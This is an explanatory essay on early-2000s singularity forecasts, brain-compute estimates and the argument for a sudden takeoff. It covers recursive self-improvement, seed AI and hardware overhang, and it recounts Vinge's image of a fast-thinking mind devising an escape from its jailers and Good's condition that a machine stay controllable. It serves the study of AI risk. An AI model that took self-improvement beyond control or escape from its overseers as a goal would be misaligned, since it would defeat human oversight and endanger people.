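# Optimistic and pessimistic singularity scenarios of the early 2000s, and the argument for a sudden transition

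## The singularity idea around 2000 and its terms

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that many writers expect to follow. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, but it took its familiar form between about 1993 and 2005, when a small circle of computer scientists, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers tried to work out when machines would overtake people, how quickly, and with what result. Some predicted an end to disease and poverty, while others predicted human extinction. Their disagreements were hard to follow because they used the word "singularity" for several different things.

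### Good's machine and Vinge's essay

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the core idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations tend to omit this condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, and the futurist Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, both end the quotation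 just before it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, kept the proviso when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he wrote for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Most later discussion starts from this essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge himself had used the term in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, where, as quoted by the online magazine Mindplex, he wrote of a "stone wall" across any clear view of the future. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut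 of technical riches.

He saw four routes to it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought intelligence amplification, his term for building up from human minds, was probably easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

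The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

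Vinge used an analogy to argue that the transition would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run through what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. "A month or two (or a day or two)" later, the post-human era would have begun, a change he could compare only to the rise of humankind. People have often used the phrase as a forecast, but it isn't based on a calculation, and as Sandberg points out, the essay contains no quantitative model.

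Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. In that case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work, and the world would end up with very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. But he thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen, because each advance in automation brought such a great economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He judged that life afterwards could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was one possibility, perhaps not the most frightening.

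### Several ideas under one name

Vinge's essay combined several claims, three of which Bostrom separated in his 1998 reply, *Singularity and Predictability*. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create superhuman AI. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point we can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

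Any of these could hold without the others. Bostrom's example was molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical building of products atom by atom with machines that can also copy themselves. With this technology but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day but no singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems and most products would take several years to change over. With superintelligence but no molecular manufacturing, there might still be a less spectacular singularity, in which nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

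Bostrom thought it was a mistake to claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable. This claim is much stronger than admitting that we know little about that world, since it also rules out learning more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the event go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would largely determine what it did with the matter it found there. The second prediction depends on the makers avoiding a serious error when they give the machine its values, and the risk of such an error became later writers' main concern.

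Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, classified the singularity differently. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who preferred to call it "the Spike", reported Sandberg's three versions. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Wall, or prediction horizon, is only the date after which events become too strange for us to forecast, and it implies nothing about how grand they will be. In the Inflexion Point, the most sober version, progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating and starts to slow. Sandberg later wrote this as a logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is existing knowledge, K is everything that can be known and r is a growth constant. Growth starts out nearly exponential, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows. Sandberg considered the Transcension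 the most dangerous idea because people tended to use it to end discussion, much as believers do with the will of God.

By 2009 Sandberg's list had grown to nine meanings. One of them, progress that becomes infinite in finite time, is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He noted that few if any people find it plausible, yet critics used it to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Most usage falls into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had described the same three as schools of thought, and the discussion site LessWrong lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of the first, Vinge of the second and Good of the third. The three support one another in their mild versions but contradict one another in their strong ones. For example, someone who describes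 the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer speed past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI must deny both that the future is unforeseeable and that smarter minds would change the pace of progress.

### The people

Much of the argument took place on the extropians mailing list, an online forum of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. Its members were mostly transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom remembers Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars, and describes the quality of the postings as varied, "putting it mildly". Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the movement a more academic footing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published the same year, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman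 AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Some transhumanists thought the singularity likely, while others expected progress in AI to bring no very sudden change.

More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason why drastically superhuman AI should follow at once. Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised to Vinge, and his attempt to answer it grew into a separate work on how to build an AI that improves itself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson also doubted, on economic grounds, that smarter machines would bring a sudden runaway.

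Three authors reached a much larger public. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Robot* in 1999. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would threaten human survival. Kurzweil, who argued that information technology improves exponentially, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

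### The vocabulary

The fullest glossary of the period is at the end of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length plan for AI that would benefit people. It defines human-equivalent AI, now usually called human-level AI, as AI that has passed a threshold of general competence at which it can understand human concepts and do work as good as a person's. Yudkowsky admitted that the definition was ambiguous, since a machine might pass the threshold in one field long before another.

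Two easily confused terms describe AI beyond that level. Transhuman AI has substantially exceeded human intelligence. The margin is similar to that between Einstein and an average person in the weak form, and between a person and a chimpanzee in the strong form. Superintelligence is enormously far beyond human ability, and "weak" has a different meaning here. Weak superintelligence thinks enormously faster than a human but not necessarily better, while strong superintelligence thinks both faster and better.

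The contrast between speed and quality comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge illustrated the power of speed alone with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of their time. He had little doubt that, after some years of thinking, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. To illustrate the limits of speed, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

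Yudkowsky also described a numerical scale, whose inventor he could not recall. On this scale, "transhuman" would mean a mind with three or four times human capacity, and "superintelligence" one with a hundred or a thousand times. The scale never caught on, and it fits the other definitions badly, since extra computing capacity might only increase speed.

A seed AI is designed to understand and improve itself, using each improvement to make the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In the 2001 glossary, a hard takeoff lasts hours or days and may start from a machine still below human level. The glossary has no matching entry for a soft takeoff. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning signs,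 and a soft takeoff as one that takes years, with a beginning and end that people may even dispute. These definitions leave a gap between about four days and a year or more. Vinge's own "month or two" from 1993 falls in that gap, and later authors have often used "hard" for takeoffs lasting months.

### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

The *Washington Post* journalist Joel Garreau brought these ideas to general readers in *Radical Evolution* (2005). He later summarised his three main scenarios in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. In Heaven, which he associated with Kurzweil, people conquer pain, ignorance and even death. In Hell, the same technologies fall into the hands of madmen or fools, and engineered microbes or self-copying machines wipe out humanity within twenty years. Joy was the leading voice warning of this scenario. Garreau linked the third scenario, Prevail, to the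 computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who often pointed out that faster hardware does not automatically make software more useful.

Garreau insisted that Prevail was a different kind of scenario from Heaven and Hell, not a midpoint between them. In both Heaven and Hell, technology drives history along a smooth curve that people can do little to steer. In Prevail, people choose the direction, and progress is measured mainly by how many people technology connects and only secondarily by transistors. He named eBay, Facebook and the spread of mobile phones as possible early signs of Prevail. They are thin evidence for it, since the same networks would also exist in the early years of Heaven or Hell.

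In *The Future of Humankind*, a review for Scientific American, Bostrom complained that Garreau's book did not separate its scenarios carefully, so readers could not tell whether they were meant as alternatives. The book had five scenarios. In the Curve, information technology keeps improving exponentially and carries neighbouring fields with it. In the Singularity, the curve leads before 2030 to greater-than-human intelligence, which then improves itself beyond our comprehension. These two scenarios describe the pace of change, while Heaven and Hell describe its result, so the Singularity could occur together with either Heaven or Hell. Bostrom also found that Hell mixed different concerns, since it included both Joy's fear of direct threats to survival and the bioethicist Leon Kass's worry that technical mastery would erode human dignity.

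### Two questions

Writers of the period often considered whether the outcome would be good or bad together with whether it would arrive abruptly or gradually, though these are separate questions. They had some reason to. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, because people would have no time to plan or correct anything. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake. But the claim that an abrupt transition would lead to a worse outcome needs its own defence. Joy's catastrophes require no sudden jump in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky took the hard takeoff seriously enough to design for it, and still held that a well-built AI could make the result enormously good. A later blog essay, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), treats a person's view as a point in a three-dimensional space, in which catastrophe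 and utopia are different combinations of more basic beliefs.

Vinge classified Kurzweil and Moravec as soft-takeoff authors. Among the authors below, the unqualified optimists all expected the singularity to arrive gradually, and those who took a sudden arrival seriously said the outcome depended on some condition.

| Author | How sudden is the arrival? | Is the outcome good or bad? |
|---|---|---|
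| Good (1965) | An explosion, duration not given | Good if people keep control |
| Vinge (1993, 2005) | Perhaps days; years would be better | Hopeful if slow, grim if sudden |
| Bostrom (1998) | Possibly very sudden | Depends on the makers' values |
| Hanson (1998) | A few years | Mixed; depends on who owns capital |
| More (1998) | Years, decades or centuries | Good |
| Moravec (1999) | Gradual | Good |
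| Joy (2000) | No sudden jump needed | Bad |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Prepares for days or hours | Very good or very bad, depending on design |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Gradual | Good |

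## Dating human-level machines by computer speed

Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the general trend in hardware, without a calculation. Other writers of the period estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine of that capacity would become affordable. Then they added time for developing the software. Each step involves a choice that can change the estimated date by a decade or more.

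### How fast is a brain?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

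The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. By his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12 instructions per second. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that an earlier version had used neuron counts and arrived at 10^13. He offered chess as a check on the later figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played with the power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

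Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and got an upper bound by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. The true requirement would be near the bottom of this range if a program can replace a group of a thousand neurons with something much simpler that does the same work, and near the top if it has to simulate every neuron.

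In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil also counted connections, but he assumed 1,000 per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, gives 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does and 10^19 for one that follows the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection.

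Kurzweil thought these disagreements mattered little, because even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. That holds if computing power per dollar doubles every year, because a tenfold error then shifts the date by a little over three years. If it doubles every two and a half years, a tenfold error shifts the date by more than eight years, and the range from 10^14 to 10^19 spans about forty years.

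### From a speed to a year

The date also depends on how much the computer can cost. Moravec argued that nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when real people were plentiful. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every year in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

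Bostrom asked when the world's best supercomputer would match the human brain, so he reached much earlier dates from the same estimate of the brain's computing power. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, the supercomputer would reach the estimate's lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and its upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. He also doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chips' power, could support predictions more than about fifteen years ahead.

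Kurzweil did not assume a fixed doubling time. When he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, he found that the doubling time itself had shrunk, from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2000. He explained this by a succession of technologies: when vacuum tubes neared their limits transistors took over, and then integrated circuits. His formula for the trend was:

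calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The fraction equals 3.4. For the year 2000 its exponent is 1, so the outer exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 its exponent is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, so the outer exponent is 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03. $1,000 then buys about 10^16 calculations per second, which matches the 2005 estimate for one brain.

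The two later dates come from raising the target. There are 100,000 cents in $1,000, so a brain's computing power for one cent means 10^21 calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil rounded the human race to 10 billion brains, or 10^26 calculations per second.

| Year | 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.000 | 10^−5 | |
| 2000 | 3.400 | 10^9.4 | |
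| 2023 | 4.505 | 10^16.0 | One brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 5.347 | 10^21.1 | One brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 6.193 | 10^26.2 | All human brains for $1,000 |

Kurzweil gave the same three years in 2001, when his estimate of the brain's computing power was twice as high. A doubling takes about eleven months on this part of the curve, so rounding removes the difference.

His dates for human-level AI and the singularity differ from all of these. He expected human-level AI in 2029, and wrote in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that people would largely have mastered the software of intelligence by then. He put the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be about a billion times as powerful as all present human intelligence.

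### What $1,000 bought

In early 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so $1,000 bought 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic or 7 × 10^13 in 8-bit arithmetic, both common in AI. The graphics card with the best value in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) provides about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic.

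Kurzweil's formula was therefore 150 to 300 times too high. To reach 10^16 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a buyer in 2023 needed about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Hardware that year matched what the formula had given for 2015 or 2016. The comparison favors Kurzweil, since it uses the chips' peak speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Counting low-precision operations is fair, because he assumed that after 2000, computers would mostly do simple neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

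The formula failed because the doubling time stopped shrinking. Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That is a factor of about 70 over fifteen years, while the formula requires more than 26,000. Progress then sped up to a doubling every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, but this was still only about half the rate the formula required. By the end of 2025 the gap for 8-bit arithmetic had grown from about 150-fold to nearly 300-fold.

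A defender of the curve argued in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* that such measurements cover a single technology, whose progress naturally flattens until another replaces it. The defender added that a graphics card sold in 2023 still lay on the century-long trend. But the card delivered about 8 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives. A gap that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers nearly twenty powers of ten. A former chip designer replied that, starting in 1997, successive hundredfold improvements had taken six, nine and eleven years. Under Kurzweil's formula, these intervals should have become shorter.

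Moravec's forecast did far better. His target was a hundredth of Kurzweil's, and $1,000 worth of chips came within a factor of two of it by 2023. By the end of 2025, the average AI chip exceeded it in 8-bit arithmetic. However, Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, whereas AI chips reach these speeds only on repetitive arithmetic.

### Adding time for software

A computer as fast as the brain still needs the right program to run a mind. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would first scan frozen brains slice by slice. By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living brains and record the details.

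Bostrom thought that much less information might be enough. A machine could learn as a child does, given the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a stream of sensory input. He cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. If the brain relied on a huge amount of genetically fixed wiring, the task would be much harder. He estimated that the necessary neuroscience would take fifteen years, until about 2012, but called this a wild guess. In 2008 he added that he put the overall probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

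Moravec expected software to improve as researchers got faster machines. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines. When they got more computing power in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. This record suggests that slow computers had held AI back, but we can't tell from it how long the remaining software would take. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after his date for the hardware.

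An early test came in 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed within the period Bostrom had given, but nobody had a human-level program to run on the machine.

Modern AI gets most of its abilities from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve the network's performance on large amounts of data. Training is closer to Bostrom's childlike learner than to Kurzweil's brain scans, and it changes the hardware requirement, because training a system takes far more computing than running it for a moment. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, according to Epoch AI. Kurzweil's $1,000 machine, at 10^16 operations per second, would have needed about a year to do this, and Moravec's, at 10^14, about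 a century.

Moravec had anticipated part of this. He expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and then to copy the results into each robot. But he still based his date for human-like machines on the price of the computer that would run them.

### Spending on training runs

The computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to greater spending. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 operations to train. Less than ten years later, Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24, about five million times as many. Meanwhile, the speed per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of roughly 25. Lower-precision arithmetic may add another factor of ten. The remaining factor of about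 20,000 came mainly from developers using more chips for longer.

Epoch AI also broke down the growth since 2018. Each year the number of chips in a large training run grew 1.69-fold, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total growth.

A forecast based on what $1,000 buys leaves out this growth. Kurzweil included rising total expenditure on computing in his equation for the growth of knowledge, but he did not model what a company might spend on a single program. Moravec's history of AI might have suggested that budgets mattered, since shrinking ones had cancelled out thirty years of hardware progress. After 2010, rising budgets added to hardware progress instead. Hardware became cheaper much more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, but the largest projects grew much faster than his method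 allowed for. His 2029 date could therefore still turn out about right, even though his price curve was wrong.

### Forecasts based on training

In a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra revised the method to focus on training. She estimated how many operations it would take to train a human-level system and how quickly developers' "effective compute" (their computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) was growing. Her forecast was the date when effective compute would reach the required number of operations. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed how the forecast had fared in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

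Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. Some were based on the brain's computing capacity and the assumption that the system would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another was based on all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra also judged that AI used computing power about 300 times less efficiently than the brain, partly by comparing other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. One reader, David Schneider-Joseph, objected in a comment reproduced in *Open Thread 422* that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020.

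The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. The strange guesses about the requirement had little effect on it, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible guess gives almost the same result. The big mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the gain was about 200% by the later estimate that Alexander cites. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for more general systems. But AlexNet's task was easy by 2020 standards, and efficiency was improving much faster on the hardest tasks. Cotra had acknowledged that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

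In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they expected. With the measured values, Davidson's model gives 2030.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach, partly because he expected new methods to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that this had not happened by early 2026, although Yudkowsky's conclusion that human-level AI would come well before 2050 looked sound. Forecasters can now also extrapolate an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. This method doesn't require estimating the brain's speed, but forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon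 is enough. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to begin serious recursive self-improvement.

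## The argument for a jump from human-level to superhuman intelligence

Predicting when the first human-level machine will arrive doesn't establish how long machines would then take to move far beyond people. Vinge spent little time on this step. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he had "little doubt" that if people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, somebody could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Max More objected to this step, and Yudkowsky tried hardest to defend it. Yudkowsky first argued from computing speed, but later replaced that argument with one about machines that redesign themselves.

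### A series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revision of a 1996 essay, asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and AIs did the research. In the opening lines, which the blogger Laurel Papworth reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), he states the trend in three ways. Computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, or every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. These are equivalent for human engineers, but an AI that thinks twice as fast as a person gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

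Suppose, then, that AIs reach human equivalence and take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the calendar time keeps halving:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After n doublings the time left before the end of the fourth year is 4/2^n years.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with a person | Years since human equivalence | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
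| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | almost 4 | 2 minutes |

If a doubling takes W subjective years, the sum is 2W, so a starting rate of one doubling every 18 months gives three years instead of four. A continuous version gives a similar answer. With W = 2, speed S follows dS/dt = (ln 2/2)S² and becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. No physical machine can run infinitely fast, so the series must break down at some point, but the argument requires only enough doublings before then to leave people far behind. Yudkowsky combined this argument with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at a date of 2021.

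The machines take three and a half years to become eight times as fast as people, and then less than six months to become a thousand times as fast. On these numbers, people would have years to notice that something was happening, but very little time at the end.

The series depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought, a premise that the essay's opening does not state. If later doublings take more, the intervals shrink more slowly or not at all. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this difficulty "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's outline of the book's argument, explicitly lists the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much on the way to superintelligence. It concludes that the passage would take "minutes to years", a range that covers both a hard and a soft takeoff.

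The series also assumes that thinking is the only limit on research. A chip factory takes just as long to build when its designers think a thousand times faster, and any experiment that has to wait for a physical process takes just as long to run.

The argument also depends on what produced the original two-year doubling. Human engineers did the work, but on ever faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He could only guess, since he had never worked there, but he thought it quite wrong to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 level. If he was right, the doubling was due mostly to human thought, which ran at constant speed throughout. The series requires this, because only then would speeding up the thinker make such a large difference.

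### Five premises

The series deals only with speed, and a mind that was merely fast might be no wiser than a person. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists many more advantages that machine minds might have. The case for a jump rests mainly on five premises.

1. A machine can think faster than neurons allow. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips in 2002 could already take billions of steps a second. An AI would have to spend part of this advantage on imitating the brain's parallelism, in which billions of neurons work at once, so the net gain is unknown. The premise supports speed but not height, meaning how far above people the machine ends up.

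2. Its owners can give it more hardware. The human line took about five million years to reach six times the prefrontal capacity expected of a primate. At one doubling every 18 months, computers cover the same ground in 3.9 years. A project with an important result might also raise the money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power at once. More hardware supports speed, and it supports height if the program can turn extra computing into better thinking.

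3. Its owners can copy it, and copies can share what they know. AIs could exchange memories and skills directly, without putting them into words. This adds researchers, and so speed. Yudkowsky expected more from pooling the hardware in one large mind, on the grounds that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

4. It can read and rewrite its own design. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't inspect or edit their neurons. This premise supports both speed and height, since a better design may be better at finding the next improvement.

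5. Nothing marks the human level as a stopping place. People are the first species on Earth clever enough to ask the question, which makes them a likely minimum for asking it and not a maximum for intelligence. This premise supports height, but it leaves the timing open.

Yudkowsky concluded that machines much less or much more intelligent than people could exist for long periods, but that a machine at the human level could not. It would stay there only if every way of improving it stopped working at the same point, which he thought too great a coincidence. This reasoning holds for a machine whose abilities are unrelated to ours. But a slowdown near the human level would not be a coincidence for a machine that learned mainly by imitating people, because its abilities would derive from theirs.

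### The scale of minds

Yudkowsky argued that all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence that starts with an amoeba. He thought the gap between an average person and a brilliant scientist looked large only because people spend their lives comparing themselves with one another. If the gap were as large as it looks, a machine might need decades to cross it, and people would see it coming.

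He based this on genetics. A complex organ needs many genes that work together, and natural selection can't build one unless nearly every member of the species already has the parts. If an eye needed five independent genes and each occurred in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a working eye. Complex machinery must therefore be almost universal within a species, and this should apply to the machinery of thought as well. The differences between people are small by comparison. An AI project that had built the shared machinery would have done nearly all the work, and would need only a small adjustment to get from an average mind to a brilliant one.

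The genetic argument shows that people have similar designs, but not that their abilities are close in the sense that matters for a takeoff, which is how much research it takes to get from one level to another. As Yudkowsky's own comparison with chimpanzees shows, a small change in design can have a very large effect, since their brains differ from ours much less in gross anatomy than in what they can achieve. This supports the case for a jump, because a few late changes might carry a machine a long way. But it also makes similarity of design a poor measure of distance in ability, and the claim that the human range is narrow relies on that measure.

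By 2008 he gave the chimpanzee comparison limited weight. He wrote that it "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which general intelligence becomes far more powerful, but acknowledged that several million years of separate evolution had left time for many small improvements to add up.

### Hardware that is already waiting

The previous estimates of when a computer would match the brain all treated software as a source of delay. That delay could also make the transition more sudden, because hardware keeps improving while programmers look for the right program. When they find it, they can run it on far more computing power than it needs. Later writers called this surplus a hardware overhang.

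If computing power doubles every 18 months and the software arrives ten years after the hardware is powerful enough, computers will by then be about 100 times as powerful as the program requires. The first human-level AI could then start as a hundred copies, or perhaps as one mind running many times faster. If computing power doubles only every two and a half years, the rate for graphics processors, the same delay gives a factor of 16. So software optimists should expect an early transition that is fairly smooth at first, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one.

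This argument works only if the last step in software is large. If programs improve gradually and use whatever hardware is available at each stage, most of the surplus computing power is already in use by the time one reaches human level.

Yudkowsky also suspected an overhang in the speed of single processors. Neurons are slow, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than about 100 steps in sequence. He guessed that much of the brain's parallelism makes up for this slowness by looking up stored answers instead of working them out, and that a medium-sized computer cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person. A reader of the 2008 essay called this "patently false" and compared the brain to a graphics processor, which does real calculation in parallel, but nobody in the exchange had a program that could settle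 the question.

### Seed AI

The later and stronger version of the argument relies on one of the five premises, the ability to rewrite one's own design. Yudkowsky developed this version through the idea of a self-improving seed AI, which he described in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and again in the 2002 paper.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of self-improving process. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant outside force works on a growing stock of material. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so the stock grows exponentially, but the brains that do the work stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the stock also improve whatever is doing the work. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process of this kind. He concluded that the historical pace of culture or technology sets neither a minimum nor a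 maximum for the pace of a seed AI. This removes one reason to expect gradual progress, along with any historical evidence for rapid progress.

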